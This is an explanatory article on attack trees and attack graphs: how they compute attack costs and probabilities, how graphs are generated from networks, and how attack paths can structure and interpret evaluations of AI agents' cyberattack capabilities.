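# Attack graphs with adversary goals and costs as a way to specify and score the cyber capabilities of AI agents

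## What are attack trees and attack graphs, and why apply them to AI agents?

Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams that show how an attacker could combine actions to reach a goal inside a computer system. A tree splits the goal into smaller goals, while a graph shows the routes through a particular system, based on its machines, connections and weaknesses. Analysts assign each action a cost and a probability of success, then work out which routes would suit a given attacker and use that to decide what to repair first. Security researchers developed both kinds of diagram with human attackers in mind. AI developers and government institutes now test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and some use the idea of an attack path to design those tests and interpret the scores.

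### A small network as a tree and as a graph

Imagine a company with three machines. Its web server faces the internet and runs software with a known flaw. A staff laptop sits behind the firewall, but its owner can log in to it from home. The customer database accepts connections only from those two machines and requires a password, which both machines store in a settings file. The attacker starts outside with an internet connection and wants to read the database.

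An attack tree puts this goal at the top, as its root. In the form that Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, made popular, everything below a goal is a way of achieving it, or a part of one. Under an OR node, any one of the branches is enough. Under an AND node, the attacker needs all of them. Schneier's own example is a safe: a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or have installed the safe badly in the first place (OR), but to overhear the combination the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud (AND). For the company, the tree looks like this:

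- Read the customer database (AND)
  - Control a machine that the database accepts (OR)
    - Exploit the flaw in the web server
    - Take over the staff laptop (AND)
      - Trick the owner into revealing the login
      - Log in to the laptop from outside
  - Find the database password

The two routes inward are the two branches under the OR. The attacker can look for the password only after taking over one of the machines, because the copies are stored there. But the tree puts "control a machine" and "find the password" side by side, as if the order did not matter.

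An attack graph shows the order of an attacker's actions. It is made up of attack steps. Each step is one action that needs certain conditions (its preconditions) and, if it succeeds, creates new ones (its result).

| Attack step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the web server | The attacker can reach the server, and its software has the flaw | The attacker controls the web server |
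| Trick the laptop's owner | The attacker can send the owner messages | The attacker knows the login |
| Log in to the laptop | The attacker knows the login, and the laptop allows logins from outside | The attacker controls the laptop |
| Find the password | The attacker controls the web server or the laptop, and that machine holds a copy | The attacker knows the password |
| Read the database | The attacker controls the web server or the laptop, and knows the password | The attacker reaches the goal |

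To draw the graph, an analyst makes a node for each condition and each step, then draws arrows from preconditions to steps and from steps to results. Two steps are linked when the result of one is a precondition of the other. AND and OR still appear in the middle column. An attack path is an ordered chain of steps from the starting position to the goal. This graph has two basic paths, one with three steps through the web server and one with four steps through the laptop.

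In one common version of an attack graph, each node is a state of the network (which machines the attacker controls, and with what privileges) and each arrow is one action. Sheyner and Wing define this kind of graph formally in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*. Let *M* be a model of the attacker, the defender and the network, and let *L(M)* be the set of all sequences of events that the model allows. Let *P* be the set of sequences in which the attacker never reaches the goal. The attack graph is then *L(M)* \ *P*, the set of allowed sequences in which the attacker does reach the goal. If this set is empty, the network is safe under the model's assumptions.

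### Where the diagrams came from, and what defenders do with them

Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories had drawn very similar "threat trees" well before Schneier's article. Attack graphs originated separately at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Phillips and Swiler presented an early version in 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* and credited their colleague Fred Cohen with the basic idea. They complained that existing scanning programs listed the weaknesses on each machine without checking whether they added up to a complete attack. They also complained that fault trees, which engineers use to trace how component failures lead to an accident, could not represent an attacker who moves from one machine to two others and then returns to the first with greater privileges.

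At the time, red teams, who play the attacker in security exercises, drew these graphs by hand. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, called this work tedious and error-prone, and *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* said it was impractical for graphs with more than about a hundred nodes. Researchers therefore turned to programs to generate the graphs.

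Defenders use the diagrams mostly to compare repairs. In the fictional company, fixing the web server removes one path but leaves the one through the laptop. Deleting the copies of the password from both machines removes both paths, which is easy to miss when checking the machines one at a time. Sheyner and Wing's software automatically searches for repairs that block every path, and in one of their examples, preventing a single action is enough to keep the intruder from the goal. A tree can also show that a much-discussed weakness hardly matters. Schneier drew one for the e-mail encryption program PGP and concluded that the length of the encryption key, which users argued about, was nearly irrelevant because an attacker had so many easier ways to read the messages.

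### Lists of stages: the kill chain and ATT&CK

Two classifications of attacker behaviour turn up constantly in work on AI and cyberattacks, and neither is an attack graph.

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven ordered stages: reconnaissance (choosing and studying the target), weaponization (preparing a malicious file), delivery, exploitation (the attacker's code runs), installation (the attacker gains a lasting presence), command and control (a channel back to the attacker) and actions on objectives, such as copying data out. In this model, the intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

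MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue, kept by the American research organisation MITRE, that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique as the "how". Unlike the stages of the kill chain, ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) reports that the catalogue had 96 techniques under 9 tactics when it was first published in May 2015. The October 2026 edition, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, including new techniques that involve AI.

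ATT&CK and the kill chain describe attacks in general, whereas an attack graph describes one system. ATT&CK labels the attacker's search for the database password as credential access, but it doesn't show that this company's web server holds a copy of the password. Strom and colleagues make a similar point about high-level models such as the kill chain, which they say do not convey how one action relates to another. The rule that one block stops the intrusion also needs care when a system has several routes. Repairing the web server breaks the chain of an attacker who is using it, but the same attacker can come back through the laptop. Hutchins and colleagues expected intruders to return and adapt in this way, and advised defenders to cover as many stages as they could.

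Sheyner and Wing's main example shows how much can depend on the layout of a particular network. Their intruder also starts outside, has to go through a web server, and wants control of an internal machine that runs a database. The shortest route takes four actions, one of which sets off an alarm. By adding a fifth action, which takes over a second internal machine, the intruder can launch the step that would set off the alarm from a place the detection system does not monitor. A list of stages does not show this longer route.

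### How evaluators test the cyber ability of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out its own actions. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup from Google DeepMind. A controlling program gives the model a task, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command in a closed test environment and returns the output, which the model uses to decide what to do next. In the paper's tests, the loop continued until the model solved the task or used up 30 turns.

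The simplest tests are question sets, often multiple-choice. They are easy to run and score, but Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it is hard to write questions that reflect real attacks and that a model cannot answer from memory. The most common method is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained security puzzle that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Unlike question sets, which require only knowledge, CTFs require the agent to act. Scoring them takes no judgement because the agent has either produced the flag or not.

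Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks can run safely, come closer to a full attack. Experts build the ranges for AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, as networks of hosts, services and weaknesses, arranged into attack chains that start when the attacker first gains access. These ranges have no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alerts, so an agent that finishes one may still fail against a well-guarded company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

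### What a score on separate puzzles leaves out

Suppose an evaluator turns each of the five attack steps in the fictional company into a separate puzzle and gives the puzzles to two agents. The first solves all but "find the password" and the second solves all but "trick the laptop's owner", so both score 80%. The first agent can't read the database, because both paths to it require finding the password. The second can still reach it through the web server. Because their scores are identical, the evaluator needs the graph to see that only the second agent is currently a danger to this company.

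Real results are uneven in the same way. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 CTF tasks to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It solved 11 (22%), but its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection and about 6% on tasks about exploiting vulnerabilities. How much such a model would help an attacker depends on which of these skills the attack needs and which the attacker already has.

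Separate puzzles also leave out work that a real attacker has to do. Each puzzle starts from a prepared position with a stated objective. In a whole attack, the agent must notice which step has become possible, carry what it learned on one machine over to the next, and back out of dead ends. Rodriguez and colleagues make a related criticism, that CTFs tend to present a single target, while a real attacker would face a complex company network. They also think the main danger of AI in this field is that it could lower the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. Testing that claim requires knowing which stages of a given attack path those are, and unconnected puzzles don't provide that information.

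### Listed steps and invented steps

In classical attack trees and graphs, someone lists the possible steps before the analysis starts, a limit that matters more for AI agents than it did for the networks of the 1990s. Schneier advised analysts to pass a tree around among colleagues, possibly for months, and admitted that they might still miss an attack. Sheyner and Wing's method guarantees that the graph includes every attack that can be built from the listed actions, but the intruder in their main example has only five kinds of action. Phillips and Swiler built their graphs from templates of known or hypothesised attacks. They noted that combining templates could reveal attacks nobody had described before, but each step in such an attack would still come from an existing template.

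An agent produces its actions as it goes instead of drawing on such a list, and some of them may be new to everyone, including its evaluators. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Some tests now have no intended path, meaning a route that the test's authors built in or wrote down beforehand. FrontierCyber, which the security-testing company Irregular uses, gives the agent an objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

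Suppose an agent takes over the fictional company's web server and then finds a previously unknown flaw in the database's own login check. The agent no longer needs the password, so deleting the password copies, which seemed to cut both paths, would not stop it. A test that gave points for each of the five listed steps would also mark this successful attack as incomplete.

Human attackers also invent steps. Hutchins and colleagues argued that a defender can still catch an intruder who uses a new exploit if the intruder reuses familiar tools in other stages of the attack. The categories in their kill chain are broad enough to cover new steps, so an exploit that nobody has seen before still counts as exploitation. But categories this broad can't be used to determine whether a path to a particular database exists, which is the reason for drawing an attack graph. A defender who discovers that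 a step is missing from the graph can add it, but an evaluator has a harder problem, because the ability to find unlisted steps may be what the test should measure.

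## How does an attack tree turn the costs and odds of single steps into a figure for the whole attack?

Each leaf of an attack tree, a node with nothing beneath it, stands for a single action. An analyst gives every leaf a value, such as its cost to the attacker, and then works out the value of each node above from the values directly beneath it, up to the root. For costs, an OR node takes the value of its cheapest branch, because the attacker needs only one, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches, because the attacker needs all of them.

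### The cheapest way into a safe

A patent on the technique, Schneier (1998), *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, works through the safe example with these invented costs:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR)
      - Bribe that person: $60,000
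      - Blackmail that person: $100,000
      - Threaten that person: $20,000
      - Overhear it (AND)
        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000
        - Get someone to say the combination: $40,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Persuade the installer to fit it badly: $100,000

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Overhearing the combination requires both actions, so it costs $60,000. The cheapest way to get the combination from a person is a threat, at $20,000. That is also cheaper than finding it written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. At the root, the thief compares this with $30,000 for picking the lock, $10,000 for cutting the safe open and $100,000 for exploiting a bad installation. Cutting is the cheapest option, so it is the attack to worry about, and breaking into the safe costs $10,000.

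Leaves can also carry yes-or-no values, such as whether an action needs special equipment, and an analyst can combine these with the costs. In the patent, cutting, lock-picking and listening all need special equipment, so the cheapest attack for a thief without it is the threat, which costs $20,000.

In his better-known 1999 article, Schneier prices the bribe at $20,000 and the threat at $60,000, and uses these figures to test a countermeasure. Suppose the owner of the safe raises the salary of the person who knows the combination, so that a successful bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest attack without equipment rises only to $60,000, because the thief turns to threats instead. The higher salary therefore adds $40,000 to the thief's costs, not the $60,000 someone would expect from looking at the bribe alone.

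Schneier also suggests that if the contents are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore any attack that costs more than that. This limit is generous because it assumes the thief is certain to succeed. A thief with an even chance of success would, on average, lose money on any attack that costs more than $50,000.

### Two meanings of OR for probabilities

At an AND node, the probabilities multiply. The patent gives listening a 60% chance of success and getting someone to say the combination a 20% chance, so overhearing it has a 12% chance. This holds only if the two actions are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds of success at the other.

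At an OR node, the rule depends on how many branches the attacker can try. An attacker who can make only one attempt picks the branch most likely to succeed, so the node takes the highest probability among its branches. An attacker who can try every branch fails only if all of them fail, so if the branches are independent, the node's probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the branches' probabilities of success.

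The difference can be large in both cost and odds. With the patent's figures, a thief limited to one attempt cuts the safe open, which costs $10,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. A thief who tries everything succeeds about 98% of the time but pays $455,000 for all the actions in the tree. For OR, the patent adds the probabilities, which is correct only when no two branches can both succeed. It is wrong for independent attempts, since lock-picking at 70% and cutting at 80% would add up to 150%.

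Cutting is both the cheapest single way into this safe and the most likely to succeed. Often no option is both, and an analyst who minimises cost alone will choose a different attack from one who maximises probability alone. *Pareto Efficient Solution of Attack-Defence Trees* (2015) therefore discards an option only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For the safe, this would keep both cutting alone (an 80% chance of success for $10,000) and cutting plus lock-picking (94% for $40,000). Choosing between them requires knowing how much the thief values the extra 14 percentage points.

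### When the calculation is valid

Two analysts can draw different trees for the same set of attacks, and a sound calculation should give them the same answer. To establish when it does, *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) first defines the meaning of a tree as the set of all attacks that reach its root, where an attack is a collection of leaf actions. A leaf contributes one attack containing one action. An OR node contributes the attacks of all its branches. An AND node contributes every attack formed by merging one attack from each branch.

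By this definition, the safe's nine leaves form eight attacks, seven with a single action and one with two. The fictional company's tree contains two attacks, one through the web server and one through the laptop, and both include the password search. The definition leaves out the order of the actions.

An analyst can now compute a value in two ways, either from leaf to root or by listing all the attacks, valuing each one and then combining the results. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that both give the same answer if the rules for AND and OR meet certain conditions. Neither rule may depend on how the branches are ordered or grouped. The AND rule, written △, must also distribute over the OR rule, written ▽:

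*x* △ (*y* ▽ *z*) = (*x* △ *y*) ▽ (*x* △ *z*)

Costs pass this test, because *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). In the company example, adding the cost of finding the password to the cost of attacking the cheaper machine gives the same result as calculating the total cost of each attack and taking the lower one. The minimum skill level an attack requires also passes. At an AND node, the attacker needs enough skill for the hardest part, and at an OR node, the attacker can choose the easiest branch.

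The cost of defence looks like a reasonable measure but fails, because calculating it from leaf to root can give a different figure from calculating it over the list of attacks. Blocking one attack requires blocking only its cheapest action, so AND takes the minimum. Blocking every alternative means paying for each, so OR takes the sum. Suppose that securing either of the company's machines costs $2,000 and deleting the password copies costs $1,000. Working from leaf to root gives the smaller of $1,000 and $2,000 + $2,000, which is $1,000. In the list of attacks, deleting the password copies is the cheapest way to block each one, so the sum is $2,000, which is wrong because it counts the same deletion twice.

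The rule for an attacker who tries everything fails for a similar reason. Suppose the attacker compromises each machine with probability 0.5 and the password search succeeds with probability 0.4. The tree gives (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.30. In the list, each attack has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so trying both appears to give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. This figure is too high because it treats the two attacks as independent, when both fail if the search they share fails.

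### A step that serves two purposes

In the company's tree the password search appears only once, so working from leaf to root gives the right answer. Some trees can't avoid repeating an action. Suppose the attacker could also bribe an administrator, who would hand over both control of a machine and the password. The bribe then belongs in two places:

- Read the customer database (AND)
  - Control a machine that the database accepts (OR)
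    - Exploit the web server: $5,000
    - Bribe the administrator: $6,000
  - Find the password (OR)
    - Search the web server: $2,000
    - Bribe the administrator: $6,000

The usual rules pick the cheaper option in each half, for a total of $7,000. The real minimum is $6,000, because one bribe covers both halves. The calculation therefore gets both the minimum cost and the cheapest attack wrong, and a defender who trusted it would work on the web server.

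Mauw and Oostdijk allow an action to occur several times within an attack, so the attacker pays for two bribes. They mention that each action could be counted once instead, but that the AND rule, △, would then have to satisfy *x* △ *x* = *x*. Taking the maximum satisfies this, so repeating a step doesn't change the skill level an attack requires. Adding costs doesn't, since $6,000 + $6,000 is not $6,000, and neither does multiplying probabilities. An analyst can avoid the error by listing the attacks and pricing each distinct action once, but this loses the quick calculation. The problem is common enough that *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power* includes a practical test of a method made for trees with repeated actions.

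### Why the cheapest attack may not be the one to expect

A cheap attack is a poor choice if it almost never works. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume a rational attacker, one who chooses the most profitable attack and stays away if none is profitable. They compute the attacker's average profit, which they call the outcome:

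Outcome = −Costs + *p* × (Gains − *π*) − (1 − *p*) × *π*⁻

Here *p* is the probability of success, *π* is the average penalty after a successful attack and *π*⁻ is the average penalty after a failed one. An average penalty is the chance of being caught times the punishment. In their first example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $150,000. Without penalties, the average profit is $1,000. Average penalties of $2,000 after success and $1,000 after failure turn this into an average loss of $100, so a rational attacker would not attack this target.

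To use the formula in a tree, an analyst gives each leaf a cost, a probability and the two penalties. At an AND node, costs and success penalties add up, probabilities multiply, and the failure penalty is an average over all the ways at least one part can fail. At an OR node, the attacker chooses the branch with the highest outcome, and the node takes all of that branch's values. The analyst assigns the full gain to every node because there is no way to tell what a partly completed attack is worth.

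Their main example is a software company whose competitor might steal unfinished code, complete it and release the product first, for a gain of $6 million. It comes from an analysis of a real company, with the numbers changed for confidentiality. The competitor has three ways to get the code:

| Way to steal the code | Cost | Chance of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | $11,000 | 0.27% | +$4,289 |
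| Physical robbery | $101,000 | 45% | +$2,489,000 |
| Bribing a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |

A rational competitor would pay nine times as much for the robbery as for the network attack, because the network attack needs an exploitable bug and the researchers put the probability of one at 0.6%. A company that looked only at cost would worry about the network attack instead. The outcomes in the table compare ways of stealing the code and are not final profits. The competitor also has to spend $1 million turning the code into a product, which succeeds 90% of the time and may end in court. Once this stage is included, the plan that begins with a robbery has an outcome of +$319,000.

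The company then considers two offers. For $2 million, one security firm would reduce a robber's chance of getting in and out with the code from 50% to 25%. The competitor's outcome would fall to −$896,000, so the attack would no longer pay. For $1 million, another firm would double the chance of catching the robber, which would leave the outcome at +$219,000. Buldas and colleagues recommend the $2 million package because the cheaper one leaves the attack profitable and the loss to be prevented is $6 million.

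### Attackers who try several options, or give up

Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, found that this method can underestimate the attacker's average profit because it assumes the attacker tries only one branch at each OR node, even when trying a second may be worth the cost. Their example is a tree of the form (A or B) and C. Each action has an 80% chance of success and costs $1,100 on average, including penalties, and a successful attack gains $10,000. (The paper doesn't specify a currency.) An attacker who tries A and C succeeds 64% of the time and makes an average profit of $6,400 − $2,200 = $4,200. Trying B as well raises the chance of success to 76.8% and the average profit to $7,680 − $3,300 = $4,380.

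The older method also handles repeated steps badly. Jürgenson and Willemson compare "A, or both B and C" with "A or B, and also A or C". Logically these are the same, and in both the best plan is simply to do A. Yet the method of Buldas and colleagues gives outcomes of 8,000 and 6,100, because in the second tree the attacker pays for A twice and has to succeed at it twice. (These results require A to succeed with probability 0.9. The paper prints 0.1, apparently by mistake.)

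Jürgenson and Willemson's replacement method examines every combination of leaf actions that would reach the root, adds up the expenses of each combination, calculates its probability of success and keeps the one most profitable for the attacker. Each action counts once, however often it appears in the tree, and the result is never lower than the older method's. But the number of combinations can double with each extra leaf and pass a million at 20 leaves. They considered the method impractical for much larger trees.

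On 500 randomly generated trees, the quick method found the same attack as the exact one only 17.4% of the time. This figure probably overstates how often the methods disagree on real trees. The random gains ranged up to a million, while the cost and penalties of each action were below a thousand, so extra attempts would nearly always have been worth the expense. When attempts are expensive relative to the gain, attackers have less reason to try several actions at once, and the two methods should agree more often.

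Both models also assume that the attacker settles on a set of actions and carries out all of them, even after one has failed. In the software company's case, the competitor would thus spend $1 million developing a product even if it had failed to steal the code. If it instead started development only after a successful robbery, the same figures, with the $2 million protection package in place, would give it an outcome of about +$577,000 rather than −$896,000, and the recommended package would no longer be enough. Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledge that real attackers may stop early, but they leave this to future work. Representing attackers who plan several steps ahead requires a model in which actions have an order.

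### Pricing the stages of the kill chain

Giving each stage of an attack its own small tree can bring back some order. Haga, Meland and Sindre (2020) do this for the seven stages of the kill chain in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*. Their trees contain the resources the attacker must acquire, rather than actions. Each stage requires all the resources listed below it (AND), such as a skill, a piece of equipment or an employee willing to take a bribe. Each resource has alternative ways to get it listed below it (OR). Every alternative has a cost range and a confidence value from 0 to 1 that reflects how much evidence supports the range.

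The analyst finds the lowest total cost by adding up the cheapest alternative at each of the seven stages, and the highest by adding up the most expensive. A wide range between the two totals may therefore mean that the attack has both a cheap and an expensive version, and not necessarily that the estimates are poor.

Their example is an attack on the electronic chart system that shows a ship's crew where they are. To study the system, the attacker could buy a hardware unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a much cheaper software version. Delivery is a costly stage because the system has no network connection, so the attacker has to reach the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. The researchers conclude that connecting the system for online updates would remove its main protection unless the operator added other protections. A single total for the attack would not have shown that the main protection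 was at the delivery stage.

The chart hardware is an option in both the reconnaissance and the delivery stages. If the attacker can use one unit for both, the sum wrongly includes its cost twice, as with the administrator's bribe.

The overall confidence value is harder to interpret. It is the average confidence in the alternatives for each resource, multiplied across all resources and stages. If every stage needed four resources, as reconnaissance does in the example, and the analyst had a confidence of 0.9 in every estimate, the total would be about 0.05. Haga and colleagues consider it natural that more resources bring more uncertainty. But splitting one resource into two to add detail would also lower the total, even though the analyst knows no less than before. Haga and colleagues suggest using the number mainly to compare attacks, which makes sense only if the models have a similar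 level of detail.

Eight security professionals tried an early version of the software. Seven had trouble telling resources from resource alternatives, though this improved with practice, and all eight agreed that seeing the resources would raise awareness of the threat. The trial did not check whether the estimated costs were accurate. Google DeepMind has since used the cost of attack stages to look for places where AI could make attacks cheaper.

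### Where the numbers come from

Schneier expected analysts to research the leaf values by reading security reports and interviewing staff. For example, an analyst might mark finding a written copy of a safe's combination as impossible because the company's manual forbids employees to write it down, then learn from interviews that some of them keep a copy in their desks. The values also depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book on securing servers, uses costs for an attacker who hires other people, but notes that time might be a better measure for a skilled intruder working alone.

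Buldas and colleagues say that their figures depend on an expert's estimates, not on rigorous studies. They defend the method by arguing that experts can judge simple events better than complex ones, and that a rough figure is often enough to tell which branch is best. In the software company's tree, the robbery is so far ahead of the other two options that even large errors in the estimates would leave it first.

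Whether the attack pays at all is much more sensitive to the estimates. The competitor's outcome of +$319,000 is an average gain of $2.43 million minus $2.11 million in expenses. If the robber's chance of getting in and out with the code were 43% instead of 50%, a difference no expert can reliably detect, the outcome would be negative and the company could save its money.

The effect of an error in a step's estimate depends on the node above it. Errors in probabilities compound under an AND node. An attack with ten independent steps succeeds 35% of the time if each step has a 90% chance, but only 11% of the time if each has an 80% chance. An OR node takes the cost of the cheapest option, so most errors in cost don't change the result. Blackmailing someone for the combination of the safe could cost half of the estimated $100,000, and cutting the safe open would still be cheapest. But the option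 that looks cheapest is the one whose cost the analyst is most likely to have underestimated, so the minimum across many uncertain options tends to be too low.

Analysts can use ranges instead of single figures, as Jürgenson and Willemson did in earlier work. If cutting the safe costs between $5,000 and $40,000 and making a threat costs between $15,000 and $30,000, the cheaper of the two costs between $5,000 and $30,000. A range shows uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, but it covers only the attacks in the tree. The true minimum cost can fall below the range if the analyst has overlooked a cheaper attack.

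Schneier's patent proposes adding "unknown attack" leaves under the OR nodes. Their cost should be low if the analyst has thought about the system only briefly, and high if a long search has found no further attacks. This includes missed attacks in the calculation, but the assigned cost reflects the analyst's effort and confidence, and an attacker may quickly find an attack that a long search missed.

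Leaf values also go out of date because attacks become easier, as Schneier warned in 1999. In the software company's tree, the network attack looks harmless because the chance that an exploitable bug exists is only 0.6%. If an AI agent could find a usable bug almost every time and every other figure stayed the same, the outcome of the network attack would rise from $4,289 to about $2.69 million. That would put it ahead of the robbery, and the company would have spent $2 million guarding against the wrong attack.

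## How are attack graphs built from a real network, and how are their paths measured?

An analyst can draw the attack graph of the fictional company's three machines on paper. For a thousand machines, a program has to build the graph from a description of the network and a list of possible attack steps. The main difficulty is then the number of combinations, and the methods researchers published between 1998 and 2006 differ mostly in how they deal with it.

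### Matching templates to a network

Phillips and Swiler's 1998 design takes three inputs. Attack templates describe generic steps and the conditions each needs. A configuration file lists the machines, their software, their users and the connections between them. An attacker profile records what the attacker starts with, such as skill, tools, money or physical access to a building.

The program can start at the goal and work backwards. For the company's database, it would look for templates that end with reading a database, fill in the names of the real machines, and look for templates that produce the conditions this step needs. A branch is complete when it reaches something the attacker already has. If it ends at something the attacker can't get, such as physical access to a locked office, the program marks it as unreachable.

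Each node in the resulting graph is a stage of the attack, and each arrow has a weight, which can be a probability of success, an average time or a cost. The weight depends on the network and the profile, so the same step can be easy for an expert and nearly impossible for a novice. An attack can also change the network, for instance by cutting a connection, and each node includes a record of such changes.

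Phillips and Swiler had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) explains that this is hard because each node describes the state of the whole network, and the number of possible states grows exponentially. If an attacker can take over any of ten machines in any order, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of captured machines and 3,628,800 orders in which to capture all ten. With 20 machines, there are more than a million sets.

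### Checking every state

A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a given rule always holds. Engineers use model checkers to find faults in circuits and communication protocols. When a rule fails, the program normally reports one sequence of events that breaks it. In a 2002 study, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues modified the model checker NuSMV to report all such sequences, which together make up the attack graph. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the study in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

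A program builds the graph from facts about the network (services, flaws, connections and which machines trust each other), the attacker's privileges on each machine, the preconditions and effects of each step, and the places that a detection system monitors. The analyst also supplies a rule, such as "the attacker never gains full control of the database machine". The program keeps every reachable state from which the attacker can still break the rule, along with the steps between those states. Sheyner's team proved that the resulting graph is complete and contains no state that is irrelevant to an attack.

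Their first example had 91 yes-or-no variables, and so 2⁹¹ possible states, but the attacker could reach only 101 of them. The program took about five seconds. After the team added two machines, four kinds of attack step and several flaws, the attacker could reach 6,190 states, and the program took two hours.

Model checking took only five minutes of those two hours. The team's own code for assembling the graph took the rest, so better code would have helped, but it would not have solved the problem. When Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's software on a network of ten machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million arrows, far too many for anyone to read.

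Lippmann and Ingols (2005), in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, found that no published system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. They wanted methods that could handle 10,000 to 100,000 machines.

### Attackers who never lose access

In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik made the problem much smaller by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained, an assumption called monotonicity. If taking over the laptop can't make the attacker lose the web server, the order in which the attacker captures the two machines doesn't matter. A program then needs to record only whether the attacker can capture each machine, which for the ten machines above means ten facts instead of 1,024 sets.

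A program builds an attack graph from the network's connections and flaws and from the preconditions and results of each exploit. If it relies on monotonicity, it can mark every condition that holds at the start, then add every exploit whose preconditions are all marked, mark the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. It never has to remove a mark, so it eventually stops. Ammann and colleagues' method outputs the shortest path to a chosen goal and all the exploits that could help reach it.

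Ou and colleagues estimate that the work grows at worst with the sixth power of the number of machines, so doubling the network could multiply the work by 64. They call this estimate very conservative. Lippmann and Ingols considered the method the best available in 2005, but thought it would handle only hundreds of machines.

Real attackers do lose access, for example when an exploit crashes the program it targets or a defender notices them and resets the passwords. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that methods based on monotonicity can't represent real situations, and proposes a more expressive one that still scales better than model checking. Ou and colleagues reply that almost every attack starts from a fault in how a network is set up, which a monotonic analysis will find even if it leaves out the details of the attack.

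This helps a defender decide what to repair. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular attacker will succeed, because an attacker who crashes the web server on the first attempt can't then search it for the password.

Stealth is also awkward to represent. An analyst can find attacks that set off no alarms by deleting every detectable step and building the graph from the rest. But if the attacker can tolerate one alarm but not two, the program has to track what has already happened, and the monotonicity assumption discards that information.

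### Deriving the graph from rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) kept the monotonicity assumption and expressed the problem in logic. The program, also called MulVAL, uses Datalog, a simple language in which every statement is either a fact or a rule for deriving new facts from existing ones.

MulVAL gets most of its facts from existing tools. Scanners report the software and known flaws on each machine, a public database describes what each flaw lets an attacker do, and a firewall management tool can list the permitted connections. MulVAL's rules describe general kinds of attack, so the analyst doesn't have to rewrite them for each new flaw. The administrator states who may access which data, and MulVAL outputs every possible access that breaks this policy. It can also trace the attack behind each one. The 2006 version outputs a complete attack graph.

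Four simplified rules are enough to derive the web server route in the fictional company. The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and the capital letters stand for any machine (M), password (P) or database (D):

- reach(M) ← allowed(internet, M)
- control(M) ← reach(M), flaw(M)
- know(P) ← control(M), stores(M, P)
- read(D) ← control(M), accepts(D, M), know(P), opens(P, D)

The program applies them to the facts about the company:

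| Facts the program uses | Fact it derives |
|---|---|
| allowed(internet, webServer) | reach(webServer) |
| reach(webServer), flaw(webServer) | control(webServer) |
| control(webServer), stores(webServer, password) | know(password) |
| control(webServer), accepts(database, webServer), know(password), opens(password, database) | read(database) |

Adding a rule for stolen logins would let the program derive control(laptop), and the last two rules would then apply to the laptop unchanged.

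The program draws the graph by making a node for each fact and for each use of a rule. Each use of a rule is an AND node, and each derived fact is an OR node. Ou and colleagues therefore describe their graph as a special kind of attack tree. Two later derivations use control(webServer), but it appears only once in the graph, whereas an ordinary tree would repeat it.

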